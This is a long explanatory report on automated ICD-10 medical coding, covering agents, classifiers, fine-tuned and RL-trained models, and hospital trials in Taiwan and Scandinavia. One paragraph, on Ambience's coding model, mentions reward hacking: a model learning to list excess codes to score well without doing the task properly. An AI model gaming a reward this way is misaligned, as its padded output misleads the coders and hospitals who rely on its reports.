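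Removing the hints lowered KREL's overall F1 only from 0.51 to 0.49, because so few codes depend on them. The count of affected codes understates how much the Guidelines matter, because it leaves out the rules on suspected or past conditions, which decide whether a code belongs on the list. KREL's search returns 467 codes per note on average, a ranking program cuts them to 49, and the model compares those with the note and keeps 10. Removing the model's final check had a much larger effect than removing the hints, lowering precision from 0.48 to 0.11.

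Another approach designs the coding workflow automatically. In Zheng, Nassar and colleagues' *MedDCR* (2025), one model proposes a workflow, another turns it into a program, and a third scores the results and comments on the errors. After 100 rounds, the best workflow with GPT-5 scored 0.51 on MDACE with about 1,000 codes, against 0.48 for PLM-ICD and 0.42 for Code Like Humans. But Code Like Humans ran on the older GPT-4o, and MedDCR scored 0.47 with that model. The GPT-4o score stayed at 0.47 when Zheng and colleagues left the coding guidelines out of the instructions for designing workflows. They put the running cost at about 17 cents per record.

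### A fixed workflow against a free agent

Code Like Humans and RAG-Coding always run their steps in the same order, but a human coder can go back to the Index after reading a note in the Tabular List. In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (2026), Yock, Cao and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the computer company ASUS tested whether a model that could go back in this way would make fewer errors.

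They drew two samples of discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. The main sample has 150 notes, split evenly into three groups by whether the note's rarest code was rare, uncommon or common. A code counted as rare if it appeared up to 100 times in PLM-ICD's training records, uncommon at 101 to 1,000 times, and common above that. The second sample has 153 notes, each with at least one code for an injury or its external cause, and its scores cover only the 480 codes of those kinds.

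Injuries are a hard test because one event can need several codes that must fit together. Suppose the man with the sore knee had sprained it by slipping in the kitchen of his house. A complete list would include:

- S83.91XA, a sprain of the right knee
- W01.0XXA, a fall from slipping or tripping
- Y92.010, the kitchen of a single-family house

The codes for the sprain and the fall must end in the same letter, here A. A coder who finds the sprain in the Index still has to know that the fall and the place where it happened have their own codes, and look them up in a separate index of external causes.

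Yock and colleagues gave their agent nine tools:

- a search of the Alphabetic Index
- a search of the drug table, which leads from a substance to a poisoning or side-effect code
- a search of the neoplasm table, which leads from a part of the body to a tumor code
- a search of the index of external causes
- a list of the subdivisions of any code
- the full Tabular List entry for a code
- the Official Guidelines, by section
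- a list of suggestions from PLM-ICD, which the researchers switched off in the main tests
- a form for submitting the final codes

The submission form accepts only codes that a search or a list of subdivisions has already returned in that session. This blocks the nonexistent code M25.564, which no search will return, but also real codes that the model has not looked up. It does not block M25.562 (left knee pain) if the model has opened the list under M25.56, or M10.9 if it has searched for gout.

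The model selects which tools to use and in what order. The table gives micro-F1 scores for the agent with two models, and for PLM-ICD and Code Like Humans.

| System | All codes: rare | All codes: uncommon | All codes: common | Injuries and causes: rare | Injuries and causes: uncommon | Injuries and causes: common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.656 | 0.256 | 0.375 | 0.435 |
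| Code Like Humans, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.560 | 0.483 | 0.607 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| Free agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.354 | 0.425 | 0.577 | 0.276 | 0.363 | 0.280 |
| Free agent, GPT-5.2 | 0.329 | 0.368 | 0.538 | 0.190 | 0.250 | 0.265 |

No system was best everywhere. On the main sample, Code Like Humans with Claude Opus 4.6 outscored the free agent with the same model in all three groups, by more than 20 points on rare codes. With GPT-5.2, the two were close on rare and uncommon codes, and the free agent was ahead on common ones (0.538 against 0.436). So for ordinary diagnoses, whether it helped to let the agent search in any order depended on the model. On injuries and external causes, the fixed workflow scored almost zero. Yock and colleagues attribute this to its single round of searching, which cannot find the companion codes for the cause and the place.

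According to the paper's text, the agent with Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on rare and uncommon injury codes, but in the paper's table PLM-ICD is slightly ahead on uncommon codes and well ahead on common ones. PLM-ICD is a classifier and doesn't look anything up. It may have learned which external-cause codes this hospital usually adds to an injury, which would not help it at a hospital with different coding practices.

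Adding PLM-ICD's suggestions to the agent's tools had mixed effects. The suggestions helped GPT-5.2 on rare codes, because it had searched too little without them, but hurt Claude Opus 4.6, which spent time checking them instead of searching the Index. On injuries, they lowered both models' scores for rare and uncommon codes.

### What the tools contributed

Yock and colleagues then took all the tools away and had the models write codes from memory. On rare codes, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.354 to 0.182, and the scores of two other models, Qwen 3.5 Plus and GLM-5 Turbo, also fell by about half. The effect was much smaller on common codes, where Qwen 3.5 Plus scored slightly higher without tools (0.566 against 0.546).

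Most of the gain on rare codes came from precision. With tools, 32% of the rare codes that Claude Opus 4.6 assigned were correct, compared with 13% without them, while its recall rose only from 32% to 40%. Part of the precision gain may come from removing non-existent codes, which the scoring method would count as rare because they never appear in the training records.

For injuries and external causes, the tools helped most with common codes. Claude Opus 4.6 found 3% of the common codes in the answer key without the tools and 24% with them. A model working from memory rarely adds the code for the place of an accident, even though that code often appears on hospital records.

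The researchers also deleted the instruction to add the cause and the place after every injury code. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same without it. GPT-5.2's score on common codes fell from 0.322 to 0.091, so it had depended on the instruction. The margins of error in this test were wide.

Yock and colleagues did not test the agent without its submission rule or with one tool removed at a time, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the index of external causes and how much from the other tools.

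### Missed searches and bad choices

Apart from non-existent codes, the errors are missed codes and real codes that do not match the hospital's. For injuries and external causes, Yock and colleagues traced each missed code to the stage where the agent lost it.

| Type of missed code | Never returned by a search or list |
|---|---|
| Injury or poisoning | 66% |
| How it happened (V, W and X codes) | 86% |
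| Place (Y92) | 83% |
| Other external causes (Y codes) | 79% |

Once the agent had found the right base code, it rarely got the seventh character wrong. These errors explain at most 3% of the misses. The paper's breakdown by stage leaves 22% of the missed injury codes unexplained.

A better search program would not solve this by itself, because the agent often did not search at all. Coders learn in training that the kitchen has a code, but the note may say only "slipped in kitchen."

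Depending on the model, 74% to 95% of the false positives were codes that the agent had opened in the Tabular List before submitting them. It had access to the official description and notes but still chose differently from the hospital.

Each agent saw far more codes than it submitted. By the paper's counts, Claude Opus 4.6 saw about 67,000 codes over the 150 notes, or roughly 450 per note. It submitted about 12 per note, of which about 7 were correct, while the hospital had assigned about 15. Models that searched more were not more accurate. Kimi K2.5 saw 178,000 codes, and only 36% of those it submitted were correct, compared with 56% for Claude Opus 4.6.

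The correct codes tended to turn up earlier in a session than the wrong ones. The difference was small but appeared in all six models, so a system could use it to flag codes found late in a session for a human coder.

One case shows how close some of these choices are. A patient came to the hospital with pain in the lower right abdomen, and the discharge diagnosis was colitis "vs." acute appendicitis. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up both conditions and consulted the Guidelines, under which hospital coders report such alternatives as if they were confirmed. It submitted K52.9 for the colitis and K35.80 for the appendicitis, and both matched the hospital's codes. It left out the raised white blood cell count, which is a sign of the inflammation. It also added G47.33 for the patient's sleep apnea, which appeared only among past conditions. The scoring program counted that as an error, though Yock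 and colleagues call the choice defensible.

They warn that some false positives come from mistakes in the hospital's MIMIC-IV codes, which serve as the answer key. The key also partly reflects what one Boston hospital chose to report, because the Official Guidelines make external-cause codes optional unless a state or insurer requires them.

The agent's instructions also contained an error. They told the model to assign Y92.9 (unspecified place) when a note does not give the place of an accident, but the Official Guidelines tell coders not to use Y92.9 then. This error may have produced some of the wrong codes.

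The injury sample is also small and tests only one kind of rule, so it cannot show whether agents have the same trouble with others, such as the rules on cancer or pregnancy. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and these may search more thoroughly or choose better.

### Can an agent learn from its errors?

If the main weakness is judgment, showing the agent its past errors might help. *LearnActCoder*, from the health services company Optum, tests this with GPT-5. One copy of the model proposes codes, and a program checks them against a reference table. Another copy, acting as a judge, reads the note and the table's descriptions, then accepts the list or asks for a new one, for up to three rounds.

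The researchers first ran the system on 25 records with known codes. Another model then wrote a short lesson for each error. Lessons about missed codes went to the copy that proposes codes, and lessons about wrong codes went to the judge. A lesson for the judge might be to reject a diagnosis that the note mentions only in passing.

On 250 other MIMIC-IV records, the lessons raised ICD-10 precision from 36.1% to 40.3% and lowered recall from 48.0% to 44.8%. F1 rose by one point, which could be chance, so the agent became more cautious but not clearly more accurate. A hospital mainly concerned about unsupported codes might accept this tradeoff, but it would have to check more carefully for missed codes.

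The model that wrote the lessons labeled 24.9% of the errors as documentation gaps, mostly cases where nothing in the discharge summary supported the hospital's code. No professional coder checked those labels.

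## Do models trained for coding make fewer errors?

Code Like Humans and competing agents give general language models reference books to use. Developers can also train a model specifically for coding, using records whose codes are already known. Such models make fewer errors than models without this training on records like those they learned from. They still do badly on rare codes, and much of their advantage can disappear on notes from another hospital or clinic.

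Dedicated models come in two kinds. A classifier gives every code on a fixed list a probability and assigns the codes whose probability is high enough. A fine-tuned language model still writes codes as text, but it has had further training on examples of medical coding.

### How a classifier scores every code

PLM-ICD, the classifier in most of the comparisons with Code Like Humans, uses a method known as label-wise attention. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, trace it to CAML, a classifier from 2018. For each code, the program works out which words in the note matter most. The words "right knee" can then count heavily for M25.561 and hardly at all for I10. It works as follows:

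1. An encoder, a network that reads text but does not write any, turns each token of the note into a vector. Together these vectors form a matrix, H, with one column per token.
2. Each code l has a vector of its own, u_l, which the program learned in training. Multiplying u_l by each token's vector gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
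3. The program adds up the token vectors, each multiplied by its weight, to get a summary of the note for that code, v_l.
4. A second learned vector, b_l, and a learned number, c_l, turn the summary into a probability between 0 and 1.
5. The program assigns the code if the probability is above a threshold.

In symbols:

a_l = softmax(Hᵀ u_l)

v_l = H a_l

probability of code l = sigmoid(b_l · v_l + c_l), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

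Suppose a note has three words, "knee", "gout" and "blood", with the vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), and that u for M25.561 is (1, 0). The scores are 2, 0 and 0, and softmax turns them into weights of about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107. The summary is about (1.57, 0.21). If b is (1, −1) and c is −1, the last step gives 1.57 − 0.21 − 1 = 0.36, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.59. Yock and colleagues set PLM-ICD's threshold at 0.45, so the program would assign the code.

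PLM-ICD adds a step that transforms the token vectors before comparing them with u_l. Its encoder was also trained on medical papers and MIMIC notes before it was trained to assign ICD codes.

The weights help a human reviewer by showing which words raised a code's probability. The fixed list also rules out invented codes. For example, the classifier has no u, b or c for M25.564, so it cannot assign that code.

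### Rare codes and new codes

A model learns to assign a code mainly from training records that contain it. If a code appears in 10 of 120,000 records, the model has ten examples of how clinicians describe the condition, and a rule that never assigned the code would be right 99.99% of the time. Training therefore pushes down the probabilities of rare codes, and few of them reach the threshold for assignment. Developers usually make this worse by using one threshold for all codes, chosen to maximize micro-F1, which depends mostly on common codes.

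Wang and colleagues used a standard version of MIMIC that leaves out every code with fewer than ten training records, so their macro-F1 scores exclude the codes on which a classifier would do worst.

A classifier cannot assign a code that is missing from its training records, however clearly the note names the disease. Motzfeldt and colleagues estimate that only about 10% of ICD-10-CM codes occur in MIMIC. If so, a classifier trained only on MIMIC cannot assign the other 90%.

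Yearly updates to the code list add to the difficulty. New codes have no training records when they take effect, and a hospital may need years to collect enough examples of the rare ones. Meanwhile, deleted codes stay on the classifier's list until someone removes them. A classifier trained on records from before October 2023 would give the man with the sore knee G20 for his Parkinson's disease, which is no longer a complete code. A check against the current list would reject G20 but could not supply G20.A1, so the claim would omit his Parkinson's disease.

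If one new code replaces one old code, a developer can rename the entry in the classifier's list. But when an update splits a code, as it did with G20, the old records do not show which new code each patient should have. A classifier therefore avoids non-existent codes only while its list is current.

### Memorizing the code list

A fine-tuned language model does not choose from a fixed list of codes, so its developers have to teach it the codes. Further training on general medical text is not enough. *Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation* (Lenz, Ustjanzew and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven open models on 149 passages from German urology notes. BioMistral, a version of Mistral 7B with extra medical training, was no better than Mistral 7B at giving three-character ICD-10 codes for tumors.

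Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on the code list, using 74,260 pairs of a code and its official description, such as E11.9 and "Type 2 diabetes mellitus without complications". Before training, three small versions of Meta's Llama gave the right code for fewer than 1% of the descriptions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini for about 3%. After training, all four scored between 97% and 99%. The test used the same pairs, so these scores show that the models had memorized the list.

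The models then did much worse when the wording changed. In a second round, the researchers trained GPT-4o mini and the smallest Llama (1 billion parameters) on descriptions with reordered words, typing errors, abbreviations and other changes. They also trained the Llama, but not GPT-4o mini, on 10,000 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, because they could not send the summaries to OpenAI under MIMIC's license. The table shows the share of codes that the smallest Llama got exactly right.

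| Test | Untrained | After the code list | After the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with reordered words | 0.01% | 36.19% | 87.51% |
| Descriptions with typing errors | 0.01% | 58.43% | 94.18% |
| Descriptions with abbreviations | 0.01% | 93.80% | 96.59% |
| Two to five descriptions together | 0.00% | 3.85% | 98.04% |
| A description inside a sentence | 0.00% | 49.48% | 97.32% |
| Full discharge summaries | 0.00% | 0.00% | 69.20% |

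Memorizing the list did not help the models code full summaries. The largest Llama, with 8 billion parameters, saw its score fall from 2.36% to 0.01%. The small model learned to code summaries only when it trained on summaries.

The 69.20% also reflects a much narrower task than coding a full record. It is the share of 2,211 summaries for which the model's first code was right, all for patients whose diseases were mainly of the heart and circulation. When Hou and colleagues counted up to four codes per summary, the share fell to 64.27%. Many patients have more than four codes, including one in the paper's example who has eleven.

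The first three characters of the first code, which give its category, were right for 87.16% of the summaries. So in 397 of the 681 summaries where the first code was wrong, the model gave the right category but the wrong detail.

A closer look at 535 wrong codes suggests that most of the remaining errors come from reading the record and applying the rules, not from memory:

- For 42%, nothing in the summary supported the code. One example is a code for tobacco dependence where the summary never mentioned smoking. The paper's wording leaves open whether the model or the hospital had assigned these codes.
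- For 38%, the summary described symptoms but lacked the measurements needed for a firm diagnosis.
- Another 12% broke a coding rule, for example by using separate codes for high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease instead of the combined code I12.9.
- The last 8% misread the context. The model coded a cervical cancer as current although a surgeon had removed it and it had not returned, the same mistake as coding the woman with the cough for breast cancer.

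None of the four groups covers nonexistent codes. Training on the list seems to have largely corrected the model's recall of the codes, but it did not teach the model when to use them.

### Learning from coded notes

Fine-tuning on even a few good examples can help. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* reports that Amazon researchers fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku on only 67 outpatient notes and raised its F1 score on 120 other notes from 40.6 to 56.9 out of 100. Without fine-tuning, the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning to reach 55.6.

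The result depended heavily on what the model was trained to write. The 56.9 came from training it to write each code followed by its description, and it scored 52.0 with the description first. Training it to write only codes lowered its score from 32.7 to 0. With so few training notes, a different sample might also have changed the result.

Patient privacy limits how many real notes developers can use, so some generate artificial ones. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (Cook, Wyatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the health software company Veradigm and the data company Snowflake did this. A program picked a code at random, added others that could plausibly occur with it, and had a language model write a matching note in the style of real ones. A search program and a language model then labeled each line of the note with codes.

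Training on these notes raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's F1 on ICD-10-CM from 0.18 to 0.70, but the test notes and their labels came from the same process as the training data. Experts then reviewed the labels on 100 notes about frailty, advanced illness and social circumstances. Against the labels they approved, the model's F1 was 0.44. It found 86% of the approved codes, but only 32% of the codes it assigned were approved.

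The low precision suggests that the model assigns too many codes. The test may exaggerate this, because the experts could only accept or reject the labels they were shown, so the model lost points for finding a correct code that the labeling process had missed. Training for coding also somewhat reduced the model's general medical knowledge, as its average score on medical exam questions fell from 82.9% to 79.9%.

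### Rewarding the right set of codes

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict the next token of the correct answer. That does not directly penalize a list for having one code too many or too few. Reinforcement learning scores the whole answer instead. Wang and colleagues at Northwestern University used a method called GRPO:

1. The model writes eight answers to the same note.
2. A program calculates the F1 score of each answer against the hospital's codes.
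3. It compares each score with the others: advantage = (score − average of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in small steps so that the model does not change too abruptly.

They also tried adding hints. After each round, a program recorded the codes the model had missed in the training notes. In the next round, it added up to five of these codes to some of the prompts, favoring rare codes. The model received no hints in the final test.

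The table gives MIMIC-IV results for classifiers and for the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. The scores cover both diagnosis and procedure codes.

| System | Micro-F1, 50 codes | Micro-F1, full list | Macro-F1, full list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAML (2018) | 0.694 | 0.546 | 0.151 |
| PLM-ICD (2022) | 0.735 | 0.596 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3, best result without training | 0.117 | 0.030 | 0.002 |
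| Qwen3, fine-tuned | 0.730 | 0.520 | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned, then GRPO | 0.736 | 0.586 | 0.206 |
| Qwen3, fine-tuned, then GRPO with hints | 0.734 | 0.587 | 0.212 |

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the improvement. GRPO added almost seven points of micro-F1 on the full list and brought Qwen3 within a point of PLM-ICD. It barely improved macro-F1, and the hints added less than a point, so the trained language model still trails the classifier on rare codes. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a classifier scores every code on its list, while a language model has to recall a rare code and write it out.

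These scores do not measure how often the trained model invented codes, because the researchers' program removed invalid codes before scoring. An answer that gave the invented code M25.564 instead of M25.561 would lose points for missing M25.561 but not for inventing M25.564.

Ambience Healthcare (2025), which sells software that drafts clinical notes, announced a medical coding model it had trained with OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service. The company reported a 27% relative improvement over 18 physicians in ICD-10 coding, measured against answers that at least four clinicians had agreed on. The announcement gives neither the number of cases nor the scores.

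The news site VentureBeat reports a gain of 12 points, which may come from the same test as the 27% figure. If it does, and the 27% is a relative increase in score, the physicians scored about 44 out of 100 and the model about 56. If the 27% is a reduction in errors, the scores were about 56 and 68. Either way, the model fell well short of the expert answers, and it was compared with physicians, not coding specialists.

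The Cognitive Revolution's *Cracking the Medical Code*, a podcast episode with an Ambience employee, also mentions reward hacking during the training. Reward hacking is when a model learns to score well without doing the task properly. For example, a reward that counted only correct codes would encourage a model to list as many codes as possible. An F1 reward discourages this because each extra wrong code lowers precision.

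### Checking a code against its neighbors

The Amazon researchers added a second step for near misses. After the model writes its codes, a program collects each code's neighbors, meaning codes under the same heading, codes one heading further away, and codes linked through the Alphabetic Index. For M25.561, the first group contains the codes for the left knee and the unspecified knee, and the second includes the code for the right ankle. A language model then reads the note and the neighbors' descriptions, but not the codes themselves, and picks the best match. Each code has at most a few hundred neighbors, so the model never has to search the full list.

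This step corrected a model's code for a left knee pain visit from M25.561 to M25.562. In another case, the model had written R78.71 (abnormal lead level in blood) where the experts had R79.9 (abnormal blood chemistry, unspecified). The step changed the code to R78.9, which is closer in meaning but still wrong.

| Model | F1 before the check | F1 after the check | F1 if the check always chose correctly |
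|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 47.2 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, fine-tuned | 56.9 | 57.6 | 67.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.6 | 55.5 | 66.4 |
| PLM-ICD | 24.8 | 29.4 | 31.9 |

The check improved the weaker models by about five points and the stronger ones hardly at all. *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* credits the check with a gain of up to 16 points for Claude 3 Haiku, but more than 15 of those points came from fine-tuning. In a separate test, where the correct code was always among the neighboring codes, the best model chose it 82.2% of the time. A check that is wrong almost one time in five will also replace some correct codes, and a stronger model has more correct codes that could be replaced.

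The last column shows that even a perfect check would leave many errors. Such a check cannot add a condition that the model overlooked, and it does not address codes that don't belong on the list. The models generally assigned too many codes, such as those for symptoms and suspected conditions. The researchers consider this better than assigning too few, because a human coder can delete an extra code more easily than notice a missing one.

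Many errors were still near misses. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 43.0 on exact matches and 53.8 when the researchers also accepted codes that were wrong only in the last two levels. Typical errors were choosing the wrong side of the body or confusing a disease with complications and the same disease without them.

### Calling a language model only for hard cases

A classifier can also be combined with a language model. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, a trained model reads a short diagnosis in Russian, predicts the first letter of the code and then lists the ten most likely three-character codes. If another small program estimates that a language model would improve the choice, a large Qwen model picks from the ten. A lightweight program also reranks the list without a language model, and a final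 step chooses between the two answers.

| Method | Correct three-character code | Cases that used a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model alone | 74.32% | 0% |
| Trained model and cheap reranking | 78.56% | 0% |
| Trained model, with Qwen choosing every time | 80.41% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without the list of ten | 81.01% | 100% |
| Full hybrid system | 83.19% | 31.97% |

The hybrid did better than the version that called Qwen every time, so the language model must sometimes have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The hybrid's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is small, at about 33 of the 1,511 test phrases. The list of ten contained the right code for 93.05% of the phrases, which limits the accuracy of any later step.

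The task is also far easier than coding a patient's record, because each phrase has one three-character answer and nobody has to decide whether a condition is worth reporting. The trained model still does badly on rare parts of the classification, where it tends to assign a code from a common chapter instead. The researchers left out codes starting with V, W and X, which cover the causes of accidents, because there were too few examples.

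A classifier can also make an agent faster. When Yock and colleagues gave their agent PLM-ICD's suggestions, the average time per note fell from 204 to 176 seconds with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 91 to 65 seconds with GPT-5.2. With Claude, the agent also made 31% fewer searches of the Index and scored lower on rare codes.

### Trained models against general models with tools

On MIMIC-IV, whether a model trained for coding does better depends on how common the code is. PLM-ICD, a classifier, scored higher on common codes, but Code Like Humans with Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high on rare ones. Most codes a hospital assigns are common. Even in notes that Yock and colleagues deliberately chose because they had rare codes, 61% of the codes in the answer key were common and only 10% were rare. A classifier can therefore be the better choice for most codes on a claim, even if it does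 worse on the rare codes that make up most of the code list.

The advantage of models trained for coding depends on having training records from the same place. On Amazon's outpatient notes, PLM-ICD scored 24.8, while Claude 3 Haiku scored 41.6 with no training for coding and no tools. PLM-ICD had learned from long hospital records, and the outpatient notes were shorter and followed different rules. Many of its errors were near misses, as its score rose to 38.4 when codes could differ in the last two levels.

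The comparison is less clear for fine-tuned language models. Wang, Hou and Cook and their colleagues compared their models with classifiers or with models that had not been fine-tuned, but not with a recent general model that could look codes up. Their results therefore don't show whether fine-tuning a small model works better than letting a large one look codes up.

Dedicated models need less computing power than agents. A classifier scores all its codes after one reading of the note, and the small Llama that Hou and colleagues trained needs only about 2 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a clinic could run it on its own computer. The agent with Claude Opus 4.6 made 64 tool calls and took 204 seconds per note, which is still far less than the half hour a human coder needs for an average inpatient. Other models were less dependable as agents, and 18% of the sessions with Kimi K2.5 ended in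 a timeout, an error or a loop.

The language model took more computing power to train, however. Wang's classifiers trained on a single graphics chip, but to code the full list the language model needed about a day of fine-tuning and then 160 hours of reinforcement learning on four chips that were each more powerful. A developer who trains another company's model also risks losing access to the result. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* now carries a notice that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Models that customers have already trained will run only until OpenAI retires the base models.

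The code list changes every October, so a dedicated model also needs regular retraining, while an agent's operators can replace the reference files. Hou and colleagues' method could shorten the wait for new codes because the official descriptions are available before the codes take effect. Their model learned to code misspelled and reworded descriptions, even for codes that appeared in its training data only in their standard wording. They did not test whether it could learn a yearly update this way and then apply the new codes to patients' notes.

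## What happened when hospitals used these systems?

Few coding systems have been used in hospital coding offices. Tangudomkit and colleagues reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found no clinical deployment. They classed 21 (87.5%) as research not validated in a real clinical setting and the other three as pilot tests.

The review slightly understates how much testing has been done, because the reviewers left out papers published after 2025 and papers that did not treat coding as text classification. It omits two randomized trials with working coders, one in Taiwan and one in Scandinavia. Reports on Mount Sinai's pilot of its lookup step, including AJMC's, give no results.

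### A 13-week trial in Taiwan

The larger trial ran from October to December 2024 at Kaohsiung Medical University's Chung-Ho Memorial Hospital. Dai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, compared manual coding with three AI systems:

- HAN (hierarchical attention network), an older classifier that highlights the key terms behind each code
- PubMedGPT-2, a small language model that learned from biomedical abstracts
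- BioMistral, the medical language model that Yu also used in Hybrid-Code

The researchers trained all three on the hospital's past discharge summaries. Eleven coding specialists enrolled, but one who was close to retirement withdrew rather than use the AI interface. The other ten had 12 years' experience on average.

Each week, a rotation schedule assigned each specialist to manual coding or to one of the three systems. The specialists knew whether they had AI help but not which system provided it. Software timed each case from when the specialist opened the coding screen until they clicked "save". After removing incomplete or faulty records, the researchers had 10,688 summaries to analyze.

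Coding was faster with each of the three systems than without AI, and the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and HAN. The article shows the savings in seconds only in a chart. For comparison, Dai and colleagues put the average time to code an inpatient record in Taiwan at 22 minutes.

The time saved did not increase with the accuracy of the suggestions. On the trial's summaries, HAN had an F1 score of 0.222, PubMedGPT-2 0.528 and BioMistral 0.754. HAN found only 17% of the codes in the answer key, yet specialists who used it finished sooner than those who coded by hand, so useful suggestions are unlikely to explain all of the time saved. Coders may also have worked faster for reasons unrelated to AI, or checked records less thoroughly when a list of codes was on the screen.

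The first of these explanations is hard to rule out because AI use rose during the trial. Under an even rotation, specialists would have used AI for about 75% of their summaries each month. The actual share was 37% in October, 80% in November and 91% in December. Dai and colleagues present the rise as growing uptake, but it also means that most of the manual cases came from the early weeks. If coders sped up over the autumn, or the cases became simpler, that improvement would look like an effect of AI. The researchers acknowledge that they did not adjust for the week of the trial.

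The trial also ended early because Taiwan was switching to a new edition of ICD-10-CM, and the early end left the rotation slightly unbalanced. The statistical tests assumed that the 10,688 summaries were independent, but only ten people coded them. One unusually fast or slow specialist could shift the averages, so the results are less certain than the p-values imply.

### Did accuracy hold up?

According to the abstract, AI help reduced coding time "while maintaining accuracy". The article compares coding times and satisfaction, but not the accuracy of the specialists' codes with and without AI. Its accuracy figures are F1 scores for the models alone.

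The answer key for those scores appears to consist of the codes that the specialists saved, many of them chosen with AI suggestions on the screen. Any wrong suggestion that a specialist accepted would therefore have counted as correct. Any such effect was too small to stand out, since the best version of BioMistral scored 0.779 on the trial's summaries and 0.798 on the hospital's older records. But the trial did not directly count the wrong suggestions that specialists accepted. To do so, the researchers could have asked other coders to code a sample of the same summaries without seeing the suggestions.

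In the satisfaction survey, which had 1,947 responses, specialists with under ten years' experience were less satisfied with the AI systems than their senior colleagues. Dai and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that experienced coders use the suggestions to check their own work, while junior coders may be unsure how to judge them. Because there were only ten participants, they treat this as a lead for later studies.

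### The Scandinavian trial

In Norway and Sweden, junior doctors often assign the codes and medical secretaries check them. Norway's Auditor General found that hospitals had miscoded up to 40% of the main diagnoses in a selection of lung disease records from 2017.

*Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* (Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of Easy-ICD, an assistant that suggests five to seven codes for a text. It combines a Swedish clinical language model with a simpler text-matching method and covers only the 415 digestive-disease codes in its training records. The participants worked online, outside their normal jobs.

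Fifteen nurses, coders and doctors each coded ten long discharge summaries, averaging 307 words, and then ten short ones, averaging 166. Nine of them coded the long notes by hand and the short ones with Easy-ICD. The other six did the reverse. A senior Swedish coder wrote the answer key.

| Notes | Median time by hand | Median time with Easy-ICD | Correct by hand | Correct with Easy-ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
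| Long | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 62% | 67% |
| Short | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 60% | 70% |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that the tool saved 123 seconds on a long note, with a 95% confidence interval of 81 to 164 seconds. On short notes, manual coding was slightly faster, but the difference could be due to chance. Both gains in accuracy could also be due to chance.

The two groups also differed in language, which could explain part of the result. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long notes by hand were Norwegian, compared with one of the six who used the tool on them. Norwegians can usually read Swedish, but probably more slowly than Swedes. The groups swapped methods for the short notes, so the mostly Norwegian group used the tool, and the tool's advantage disappeared. The published analysis does not separate the effect of the tool from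 the effect of language.

Chomutare and colleagues also describe two earlier studies with contrasting results. In one, a rule-based program assigned 160,000 codes over 16 months, about 100 times faster than people, with an F1 score of around 0.61. In the other, a language model at a Taiwanese hospital saved coders almost no time but raised their median F1 from 0.832 to 0.922. This second study scored the coders' final work and not just the model's suggestions, which the Kaohsiung trial did not do.

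### Moving a system to another hospital

Dai and colleagues also ran their models, without retraining, on past records from Taitung MacKay Memorial Hospital, on the other side of Taiwan. The table gives the scores of the best version of BioMistral.

| Records | Precision | Recall | F1, all codes | F1, 50 most common codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaohsiung, during the trial | 0.807 | 0.752 | 0.779 | 0.920 |
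| Taitung, 2021 to 2022 | 0.685 | 0.594 | 0.636 | 0.757 |

At Taitung, about three in ten of the model's codes did not match the hospital's, and the model missed four in ten of the hospital's codes. The performance of older models fell further. One general-purpose text classifier's precision dropped from 0.875 to 0.137.

Some errors occurred because the training records ended in March 2021. For example, the model never produced Z86.16 (personal history of COVID-19) because the code did not occur in those records. Other errors came from differences in how doctors write. Doctors in Kaohsiung put most codable conditions in the discharge diagnosis section, while doctors in Taitung spread them over several sections. Both hospitals use the same national document format, which Dai and colleagues think helped the model. A hospital with a different format might see a larger drop.

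Local coding habits may matter too. *Decomposing Error and Style in Automated Clinical Coding* (Shing, Moriarty and colleagues, 2026) compared two teams that had coded the same 110 outpatient notes. Both teams used 73% of the codes that either team used. After clinical coders removed every code they could not defend, that share rose only to 77%.

For example, in one note for a patient with constipation, one team chose K59.00 (unspecified) and the other chose K59.09 (other constipation). One team also added a code for missing COVID-19 vaccination, while the other added one for the patient's paralysis. An auditor judged all four codes defensible.

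Shing and colleagues at Amazon call such habits coding style. They had a language model rate each data source from 1 to 5 on questions such as how many of a patient's conditions its coders report and how readily they infer a diagnosis from medicines or test results. Adding a description of that style to the instructions of Claude Opus 4.8, with no further training, raised its F1 score from 28.8 to 55.2 out of 100 on records from several hospitals' outpatient clinics. On the other three outpatient sets, the score rose by 15 to 22 points.

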